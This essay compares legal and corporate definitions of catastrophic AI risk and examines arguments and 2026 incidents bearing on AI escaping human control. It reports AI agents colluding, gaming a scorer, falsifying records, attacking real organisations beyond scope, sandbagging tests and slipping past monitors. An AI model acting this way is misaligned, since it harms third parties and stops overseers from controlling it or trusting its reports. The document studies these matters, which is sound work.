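California has the more exact of the two main legal definitions. SB 53, a state law of September 2025, applies to "frontier" models, meaning those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces (AGORA is an archive of AI laws), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to either of two results. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people. The other is more than a billion dollars of damage to property. The harm must arise from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of these things:

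- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and harm from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form. The legislature fixed the size of the harm that the definition covers, but it left each developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to decide which capabilities indicate a risk of that harm. These developers must publish a safety framework that includes their capability thresholds.

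The threshold of more than 50 casualties was negotiated and is not based on any fact about AI. California State Assembly staff described an earlier draft with a threshold of 100 people, and an Assembly analysis of a later draft gives it as 50. From 2027, a state agency will review the law's definitions of frontier models and developers every year, but the review will not cover the harm threshold.

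The EU's AI Act sets no threshold for deaths. The European Commission's definitions page, *Article 3*, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A "systemic risk" is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale, for example through the products that other firms build on a model. The only figure is a training threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, above which the Act presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities.

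The term "systemic risk" is easy to misread because the International AI Safety Report and the EU define it differently. The report uses it for risks that come from the widespread use of AI, such as changes to a labour market. The EU's definition also covers the risk of a terrorist using an advanced model to make a pathogen.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet the Act's duties. Companies must set their own "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises the measure. They must set these thresholds in advance and then keep each risk below its threshold, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out. Two companies can therefore follow the code with different thresholds. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where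 GPAI means general-purpose AI, also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of obeying the law. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, the safety chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

### The companies' definitions

OpenAI defines catastrophic risk in two documents, with very different thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document for complying with Californian and European rules, covers risks including any in which a model contributes to more than 50 fatalities or a billion dollars of damage in one incident. It sorts these risks into cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at "thousands" of casualties or "hundreds of billions" of dollars of damage. If these mean at least 2,000 casualties and $200 billion,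 it requires at least 40 times as many casualties or 200 times as much damage. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, reportedly because the document no longer fits the systems the company builds (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes how the company contains a model in an isolated environment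 during research, tests and monitors it while staff use it, and protects against misuse and misalignment after release.

Anthropic has moved the same way, and its definition is much closer to the existential one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in what the company calls its plain meaning, the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The policy gives no general figure, although a footnote on new biological and chemical weapons sets the threshold at consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. This version took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. A month before it took effect, Anthropic (2026) published an *Advanced AI Framework* recommending that governments adopt a definition in line with SB 53. The two positions are compatible, since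 courts need a threshold they can apply and a company may reserve its own policy for the worst cases. But readers have to check which document an Anthropic warning of "catastrophic risk" comes from.

Some of Anthropic's capability thresholds are precise. For example, the company would consider its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research met if the rate of progress doubled and automation was plausibly the cause. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, and because the gains multiply, the total is 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

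Crossing a threshold now commits Anthropic to less than it used to. GovAI explains that under early versions of its policy, the company promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot follow the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. That may be right, but it makes the threshold less of a limit on development and more of a forecast.

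Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model may pose a severe risk unless the company adds protections. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares company policies with the EU code, dates version 3.0 of the framework to September 2025.

### One attack under each definition

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to attack the computers that run a region's hospitals and power supply. Sixty people die, and the attack causes $2 billion in property damage. The model wrote the code for the break-in, but the criminals chose every target and approved every step.

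Both figures exceed SB 53's thresholds, but the attack probably falls outside the definition. The model gave no help with a weapon of the listed kinds, it acted under oversight, and it did what its users wanted. If the criminals had to trick it into ignoring its developer's rules, a lawyer might argue that the model evaded the developer's control, though it is more natural to say that the criminals evaded it.

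The same 60 deaths would fit the definition if the criminals had given the model a goal and it had carried out the attack without supervision. They would also fit if the criminals had supervised everything but had released a nerve agent they made with the model's expert-level help. In either case, the developer would have to report the incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it.

| Definition | Does the supervised attack count? | What decides it |
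|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | What the model did, since both figures are high enough |
| EU AI Act | Probably | Whether the danger comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely in the EU |
| EU code of practice | It depends on the company | The line that the company drew beforehand |
| Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | 60 deaths are more than 50 |
| Preparedness Framework (2025) | No | Severe harm starts in the thousands |
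| Responsible Scaling Policy | No | The attack neither threatens humanity's survival nor destabilises global systems |
| Anthropic's proposal to governments | Probably not, if they copy SB 53 | The same as for SB 53 |
| Frontier Safety Framework | The death toll does not settle it | What the model was able to do |
| Existential risk | No | Humanity recovers |

The attack would still matter under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, even though it did too little harm to count as catastrophic. The framework requires safeguards for a model that reaches its High threshold for cybersecurity, which covers the ability to automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Investigators might conclude from this one attack that the model had that ability.

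An AI ethicist could examine the case without settling any of this, and would ask why the hospitals were so poorly protected, whether the company had ignored warnings, and who owes what to the families.

### Why people with different forecasts can agree on a line

A capability threshold lets people act before anyone is hurt. In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on its Astra model because it might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the company required stronger safeguards for it.

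Nobody involved in that decision needed an opinion about extinction. Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-five chance of ending humanity and someone who puts it at one in a million can both see why a machine that breaks into well-protected systems needs guarding, and both can check whether the company did what it had promised. A legislator who thinks talk of superintelligence is nonsense can vote for SB 53 because of its clause about chemical weapons. This is probably the main reason thresholds were written into law and the one-sentence statement of 2023 was not.

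The tests are less reliable than the scheme requires. During testing in the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No monitoring was running because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, as reported by Constantin. A threshold doesn't help if the developer misjudges whether a model has crossed it. In February Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. A model may also do worse on a test than it could, which OpenAI calls "sandbagging". OpenAI therefore treats a single test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and has sometimes counted a model as over a threshold because it could not show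 otherwise. This is sensible, but it means that whether a model counts as over a threshold depends as much on the company's uncertainty as on the danger.

Another concern is that OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, ran the tests and judged the result itself, and was rewriting the framework in the same weeks. SB 53 provides a modest check by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic has proposed a stronger check, in which independent evaluators with no financial interest in the developer would publish their own assessments.

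### What the line leaves out

The largest omission from the catastrophic-risk framing is permanence. SB 53 puts a disaster that kills 51 people in the same category as one that kills everybody. The companies' criteria are somewhat better. OpenAI's fifth criterion includes irremediable harm, but a sudden disaster also qualifies even if people can recover from it. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage and so "irreversibly" raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. That comes close to the idea of existential risk, because the loss is one of future safety and may involve no immediate deaths, but it still isn't a test of whether humanity could ever recover.

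SB 53 doesn't cover slow harm because it requires a "single incident". If a system that advises doctors caused one avoidable death a week for 20 years, about 1,040 people would die without any incident coming near the threshold. A society that handed its decisions to machines over several generations, peacefully and without property damage, would never reach the threshold either. The EU's definition suits such cases better because it mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole and doesn't require a single event. Applying it to gradual harm is harder. Harmful manipulation is perhaps the most gradual of OpenAI's four legal categories, and OpenAI calls its approach to it exploratory and expects to deal with it largely by monitoring models after release.

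Most of what AI ethicists study falls below the threshold for catastrophic risk, including the biased decisions that dominate their conference papers. The companies do not claim that these harms are unimportant. Anthropic refers to its rules for users and its research on social effects, and OpenAI notes that its other safety work covers less severe harms. SB 53 also covers some harms below its own threshold, because a developer must report even one death or injury from a loss of control. Still, a company could truthfully announce that its model poses little catastrophic risk while thousands of people have good grounds to sue over it. Readers can easily mistake "low catastrophic risk" for "safe."

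### The three framings side by side

| | AI ethics | Existential risk | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Unfair treatment, surveillance, lost work, unaccountable decisions | Extinction, irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment | Mass casualties or enormous damage |
| Threshold | None; one wronged person is enough | Humanity can never recover | A stated size, from 50 casualties to a pandemic like COVID-19 |
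| Cause | Companies, governments and the institutions that use AI | Mostly misalignment, but also misuse and structural change | Particular abilities and conduct of a model, such as help with weapons or escape from control |
| Horizon | Now | Years to centuries, often with no date | The model in training and the next few after it |
| Evidence | Documented cases, measurements, the accounts of people affected | Arguments from premises, forecasts, early warning signs | Capability tests, incident reports |
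| Remedy | Audits, lawsuits, regulation, a say for those affected | Alignment research, and keeping the power to stop | Safeguards, security, monitoring, pauses |

Permanent disempowerment without any deaths is an existential risk but not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* places existential risk at the top end of catastrophic risk, which works for sudden extinction through an engineered virus but not for this kind of disempowerment.

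A disaster can count as catastrophic and still be far smaller than extinction. The smallest disaster that meets California's casualty test involves 51 people, while extinction would involve about 8 billion, some 160 million times as many. A company's report that a model has crossed a catastrophic-risk threshold is good evidence that the model could contribute to a large disaster. Showing that it could lead to extinction takes a further argument about why nobody could stop the harm and why it would reach everyone.

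## Testing the argument that AI could escape human control

The best-known argument that people might be unable to stop a harmful AI system has three premises and a conclusion. Vold and Harris present their own version of it.

1. AI will greatly exceed human ability.
2. Its goals need not be ours.
3. Most goals give an agent reason to gain resources and resist shutdown.
4. People could therefore lose control of AI for good.

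The first premise usually rests on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. The premise is about ability in general, including science, planning and persuasion, so programs that already beat every human at Go don't establish it.

The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom formulated in 2012. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, illustrate the thesis with chess computers, which differ enormously in strength but all have the same goal. Bostrom's extreme example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

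The third premise is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Stuart Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even though nobody gave it the goal of self-preservation. Money, computing power and information would likewise help an agent make paperclips, win at chess or cure cancer.

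The argument needs all three premises. If AI never far exceeds human ability, people can correct a system that has the wrong goals. If great intelligence brings good goals with it, there are no wrong goals to correct. And if strange goals gave an AI no reason to seek power, it would be a nuisance rather than a threat, even if its only goal were to make paperclips.

### How fast machines could improve

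In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the fast version of the first premise, that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, and objects only to the growth that would have to follow. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years, so most defenders assume faster growth, usually hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a famous 1960 model of world population, which projected hyperbolic growth forward to an infinite population by 2026.

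He gives five reasons for doubt. First, extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Second, good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Third, bottlenecks limit overall speed. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the last tenth, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Fourth, physical limits constrain progress, as when transistors shrink to about ten times the width of an atom. Fifth, performance grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains.

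How much this proves depends on a race between two quantities. Bostrom writes the rate at which intelligence grows as the design effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of the next improvement. Suppose, as an illustration, that effort rises with intelligence I as I^p and difficulty rises as I^r. Then, for some constant c,

dI/dt = c × I^(p − r).

Growth is exponential if p − r is exactly 1, hyperbolic if it is more, and slower than exponential if it is less. Harder ideas (a larger r) therefore slow growth but don't rule out an explosion. Thorstad notes that many defenders already build falling research productivity into their models. His examples also come from human research, where finding a new drug doesn't produce more researchers or more talented ones. If better AI means researchers who are cleverer and cheap enough to run by the million, p could be large. The argument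 depends mainly on how large p is, which data on drug approvals can't establish.

The argument about control can also work with less growth than Thorstad disputes. *Rebooting the singularity*, which defends the singularity hypothesis against recent philosophical criticism, uses "singularity" to mean only a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. And an AI system might overpower people by outdoing them in a few strategically important fields, without being superintelligent in every field. Thorstad's case does weaken the version of the argument in which people lose control within days, before anyone can react.

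Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, adds the more specific point that even a highly intelligent agent has to wait for experiments. In his simulation, an agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a fraction r of the hypotheses is productive. Its chance of a productive test is β + (1 − β)r. With r at 1 per cent, a superintelligent agent (β = 0.9) succeeds 90.1 per cent of the time and an ordinary one (β = 0.1) 10.9 per cent, so the first is only about eight times as fast. When each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish instead of 9.4.

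The limit on speed follows partly from the simulation's design, in which intelligence changes only which hypothesis is tested next. A real researcher might also invent a quicker test. Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital work. Much AI research is digital, so his point applies less to whether AI could improve itself than to what it could do in the physical world afterwards.

### Whether intelligence brings good goals

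Müller and Cannon accept the first two premises, each in its own sense, but deny that they can be combined. They use a shorter version of the argument, in which the first premise already includes the loss of control, and reason as follows.

1. The first premise is about general intelligence, the broad human kind but more of it.
2. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal.
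3. An argument is invalid if its central term changes meaning between the premises.
4. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second is false or at least unsupported, because a generally intelligent agent could examine its goals and revise them.
5. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first is in trouble, because an agent with nothing else could not step outside its task and become a danger.

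The fourth step relies on an analogy with people. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to see that as a waste of a life, so something far more intelligent could presumably question its goal too. Müller and Cannon support the fifth step by pointing out that AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but threatens nobody, since it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But a system that can realise this is already reasoning about more than the game, and they find it arbitrary to suppose that it would stop before asking whether winning at Go matters. They conclude that no sound argument of this kind yet exists, but accept that they could be wrong and that badly designed instrumental AI could still do great damage.

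Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but asks what standard it would use. If its goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, it still has that goal while it is deciding, so it will choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which is usually keeping the goal. He allows for exceptions, such as a stronger AI that offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips in return for a change of goal and threatens to destroy every paperclip otherwise.

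On this account, the Go machine can consider the thought that killing everyone is bad without accepting it. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Whether it also makes the agent more likely to believe that killing is bad depends on whether that is true independently of anyone's goals. Häggström concedes that his defence would fail if three contested philosophical claims all held: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that whoever knows them must act on them. He also admits that his defence is partly circular, since he assumed from the start that a stable final goal, such as making paperclips, is possible.

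Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* concentrates its defence of orthogonality on the third of these claims. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals but leaves open how closely intelligence is tied to moral reasoning. A superintelligence could therefore write the best ethics papers in the world without caring about their conclusions. But in a 2020 survey, 41 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something thereby has some motivation to do it.

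Dung answers that even strict internalism offers no protection, because it is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine said killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strict internalist would say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but everyone would still be dead. Defining superintelligence to require sincere moral judgement wouldn't defeat the argument either, since the argument requires only a machine that can outmanoeuvre people.

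This answers the charge of invalidity, but it also shows that the second premise is modest. Orthogonality means only that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible, and how likely one is depends on how people build it. Dung reports the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral features of the world and learning to respond to everything else may depend on each other, in which case highly capable systems would tend to turn out decent.

 

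Dung contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its results. Engineers can train a large model to pursue almost any reward, even a pointless one, and some game-playing agents have moved endlessly in circles to collect points instead of playing as their makers intended. Dung considers it an open question whether engineers could do the same with a system that has the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

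### From useful to catastrophic

Power would help with most goals, but most agents would not necessarily seize it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument. In Carlsmith's version, people will be able to build powerful AI agents by 2070 and will have strong incentives to do so. Safe agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, and humanity will eventually lose all of its power. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that writers conflate under the name "instrumental convergence", and compares power with money.

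| Claim | A person and money | AI and power |
|---|---|---|
| Goal realisation | Money would help her get most of what she wants | Power would help with most goals |
| Goal pursuit | She works for a salary | Many AI systems will seek some power |
| Catastrophic goal pursuit | She would do grave harm to others for more | Many will seek so much that humanity loses its power for good |

Only the last row supports Carlsmith's conclusion. Most people could use the money in a bank vault but wouldn't rob the bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An agent with several goals won't necessarily sacrifice the others for one of them.

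The main informal argument for the last row is that developers will deploy misaligned systems. Thorstad agrees that they will, but only in a weak sense of "misaligned" that would include a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The argument requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that values something else so much that it outweighs everything.

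Smaller failures have occurred in the laboratory. An agent that earned rewards for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. This second case also complicates Dung's view that the reward fixes the goal, since the agent had learned a goal that its trainers never rewarded for its own sake. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right reasons.

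A model's answers to moral questions are weak evidence of how it will act. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into price-fixing in a business test, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. Such answers show that a model knows what is right, but Dung argues that a system can know this without caring about it.

The formal argument comes from a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They model an agent that moves between states, each with a reward, and define its power in a state as

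power = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V* − R].

Here V* is the most reward the agent could collect from that state onwards, R is the reward for being in that state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. They prove that, under most ways of reassigning the rewards, states with more options give the agent at least as much power as states with fewer.

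Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to permanent shutdown, and the other leads to a hall from which the agent can enter either of two rooms and stay there. The three end states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, the hall has none, and the agent maximizes its long-run reward. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so the agent avoids it in the other four. With 99 rooms instead of two, shutdown would have the highest reward in only 1% of the possible orders.

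One of Thorstad's three objections is that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, while the argument requires an AI to have a reason to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues suggest that these behaviors lead to disempowering humanity, but offer little support for this. An agent could keep its options open to save the whales, and getting rid of people might even reduce its options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

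Another objection replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same counting argument, most reward functions would now send the agent there. If that is right, engineers have an easy fix. If it is wrong because a clever agent would treat all of Dreamland as one state, then counting states is not a good guide to behaviour. A defender might answer that training ties an agent's rewards to results in the outside world, so the agent would not seek Dreamland. But that answer explains the agent's behaviour by its training rather than by the theorem.

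The last and more fundamental objection is that training does not assign an AI system's values at random. Most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would lead her to rob old ladies, but she isn't decent by luck, because her upbringing did not assign her values at random either.

These objections show that the theorem fails as a forecast, but not that AI systems will leave people in charge. Thorstad mainly claims that the leading arguments fail to establish that AI will take control. He goes further, though, when he expects a superintelligence with imperfect training to conclude reliably that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. This assumes that a system that learns what is moral will also be motivated to act on it. The behavior of real systems when a task conflicts with their instructions is better evidence on that point than either side's thought experiments.

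### The record to 2025, and AI's part in AI research

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) found no evidence, as of 30 November 2025, of sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or lethal misalignment that engineers could not fix. He counted "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion in the 60 years since Good proposed the idea. He also reported that people, not models, had designed every major new architecture from 2023 to 2025. Annual research spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

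Some of this was weak evidence even then. A model cannot score more than 100 per cent on MMLU, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. El Louadi also presents a graph in which progress follows a smooth line with no sign of self-acceleration. But he calculated the line by combining the growth in computing power with a known scaling law, so it would have been smooth regardless of how the models actually performed. For nearly all of those 60 years, no machine could do AI research, so Good's loop could not have started.

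His data end in the third quarter of 2025. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that a model had crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. Investigators of that summer's security incidents also relied on AI for much of their research. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. Reading those at one a minute, eight hours a day, would take a person more than 50 years. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, handed much of its analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

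AI is greatly speeding up this kind of research on AI. This is still some way from Good's loop, because people chose the questions and reading transcripts does not by itself produce a more capable model. But El Louadi's description of models as passive products of human research is no longer accurate, and his claim about strategic awareness has held up even less well.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models on a benchmark that asks AI agents to exploit known flaws in practice software. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three investigators spent six days at OpenAI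 and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could get a passing mark on impossible tasks. The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others, with little left to lose on their own tasks, agreed to experiments that risked ending their runs. The agents were trying to get round a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place.

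Many agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. In the reasoning that the investigators read, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not human overseers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, another personal account by an investigator, calls the incident a "major warning shot".

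On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models, each working alone, had broken into the systems of three organisations during security exercises. It later found a fourth case, from January. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

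Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and then entered a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copying user data and deleting records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

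Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that interpretation and named two faults, recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from midway points in the incident with stronger hints that the targets were real. The model more readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but it still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

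The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a third group of cases in August. According to institute figures quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one security exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, describes the most serious, an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The project's developer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The test conditions were deliberately permissive, with filters against misuse turned off and, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, the exercise intentionally connected to the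 internet.

### Reckless pursuit of a task and lasting hostile aims

The two better-documented groups of incidents can be compared with what the loss-of-control argument would lead one to expect.

| Expected behaviour | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking access and resources for an ordinary task | Yes, including other organisations' credentials and servers | Yes; Mythos 5 even looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number |
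| Protecting themselves | Mixed; some risked their own runs to help others | Not reported; some tried to stop the task |
| Hiding what they did | Yes, mostly from the scorer | None found |
| Working together | About 1,200 agents | No |
| Aims beyond the test | Helping other agents cheat | None found |
| Keeping people from regaining control | Hugging Face cut them off by 13 July; OpenAI's own systems remained compromised for longer | No |

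The first row shows instrumental convergence on a small scale. Nobody gave Mythos 5 a goal of getting money. It sought a phone number to register an email address, which it needed to open an account for the exercise. This is Thorstad's goal pursuit, and it went well beyond earning a salary, since the model also broke into other people's computers. It fell far short of his catastrophic goal pursuit because no model tried to gain power over humanity. The agents at OpenAI were focused on their scores.

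The incidents also count against the hope that moral understanding will be enough to stop AI agents from doing wrong, because hundreds of agents recognised that an attack was wrong and still joined it. On this point the evidence favours Dung over Thorstad, at least for current systems tested with their usual safeguards off.

Reckless pursuit of a task does not show that a model has a lasting hostile aim. An agent with such an aim would be expected to pursue it across tasks, even when no task called for it, and to protect its ability to act later. Anthropic looked for goals beyond the assigned task and found none, and in some runs its models tried to stop, which would be odd behavior for a hostile agent. The OpenAI agents that risked their own runs also don't fit the idea of a self-preserving machine well. Their readiness to help other agents cheat is harder to dismiss, because it went beyond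 their own tasks and sometimes ruined their chance of success. But it may only have been a habit of cooperation that they learned in training and misapplied.

It is also less certain than the findings suggest that the models had no hostile aims. Much of the evidence about motives is the reasoning that models write out as they work, and Anthropic had to retract its first account because it had taken that reasoning at face value. Interpretability tests, which examine a model's internal activity, gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 was sometimes less sure it was in a simulation than its written reasoning indicated. METR's conclusions about OpenAI's agents depend on the same kind of text. METR also did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

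If recklessness is a by-product of training, better training should reduce it, and there are signs that it does. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. However, the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the lower rate to real conditions. Anthropic also found that one set of its automatic monitors would have missed the original incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led them to classify it as having no real stakes.

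None of this would reassure a defender of the original argument, which does not assume that AI is hostile. A system that only pursues its task could still cause a disaster if it were capable enough and the task were misdirected. The agents in the summer's incidents lacked the ability described in the first premise. Some 700 of them working together could break into a company, but they could not stay there once its staff cut off their access. For people to lose control permanently, an AI system would have to be able to stop anyone from cutting off its access, indefinitely. Whether it could then also kill everyone is a separate question that depends on its physical means.

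## Testing the argument that people could misuse AI to end humanity

An AI system can be dangerous in the hands of someone with bad goals, even if it has none of its own. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reports that there is no consensus on how likely a catastrophe is, either from such misuse or from AI that escapes human control.

The argument about malicious users combines three claims, and people often take evidence for one of them as evidence for all.

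| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| AI makes attacks easier | A comparison of similar people working with and without AI |
| AI makes mass-casualty attacks likely | All of that, plus how many people want to kill on such a scale and what else stops them |
| AI misuse could be existential | An account of why nobody could stop the harm, and why humanity could never recover from it |

Sienicki and Sienicki use the common term "uplift" for the ability that AI adds. An uplift measurement holds only for the users, task, model and baseline tested. For example, someone who writes a better plan with a chatbot's help may still fail in the laboratory.

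The likelihood of mass-casualty attacks also depends on motive. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 people would release a deadly pathogen if they could, and that each has a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding in a given decade. The expected number of attacks is 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1. If AI made success ten times as likely, the expected number would rise to one. But if each person had started with a one-in-10-million chance, the same tenfold increase would give only 0.001 expected attacks. Testing the AI model could not show which starting chance is correct.

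Sienicki and Sienicki describe six steps that would have to follow a dangerous use of AI for it to end in an existential catastrophe: it has serious effects in the real world, the effects spread widely, people fail to stop them, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, survivors fail to preserve or rebuild what they need, and the loss becomes permanent. They want separate evidence for each step. If each step had a 50% chance of following from the one before, 1 dangerous use in 64 would end in an existential catastrophe (0.5^6 ≈ 0.016). The real chances are unknown and differ from route to route, and blocking one route leaves the others open.

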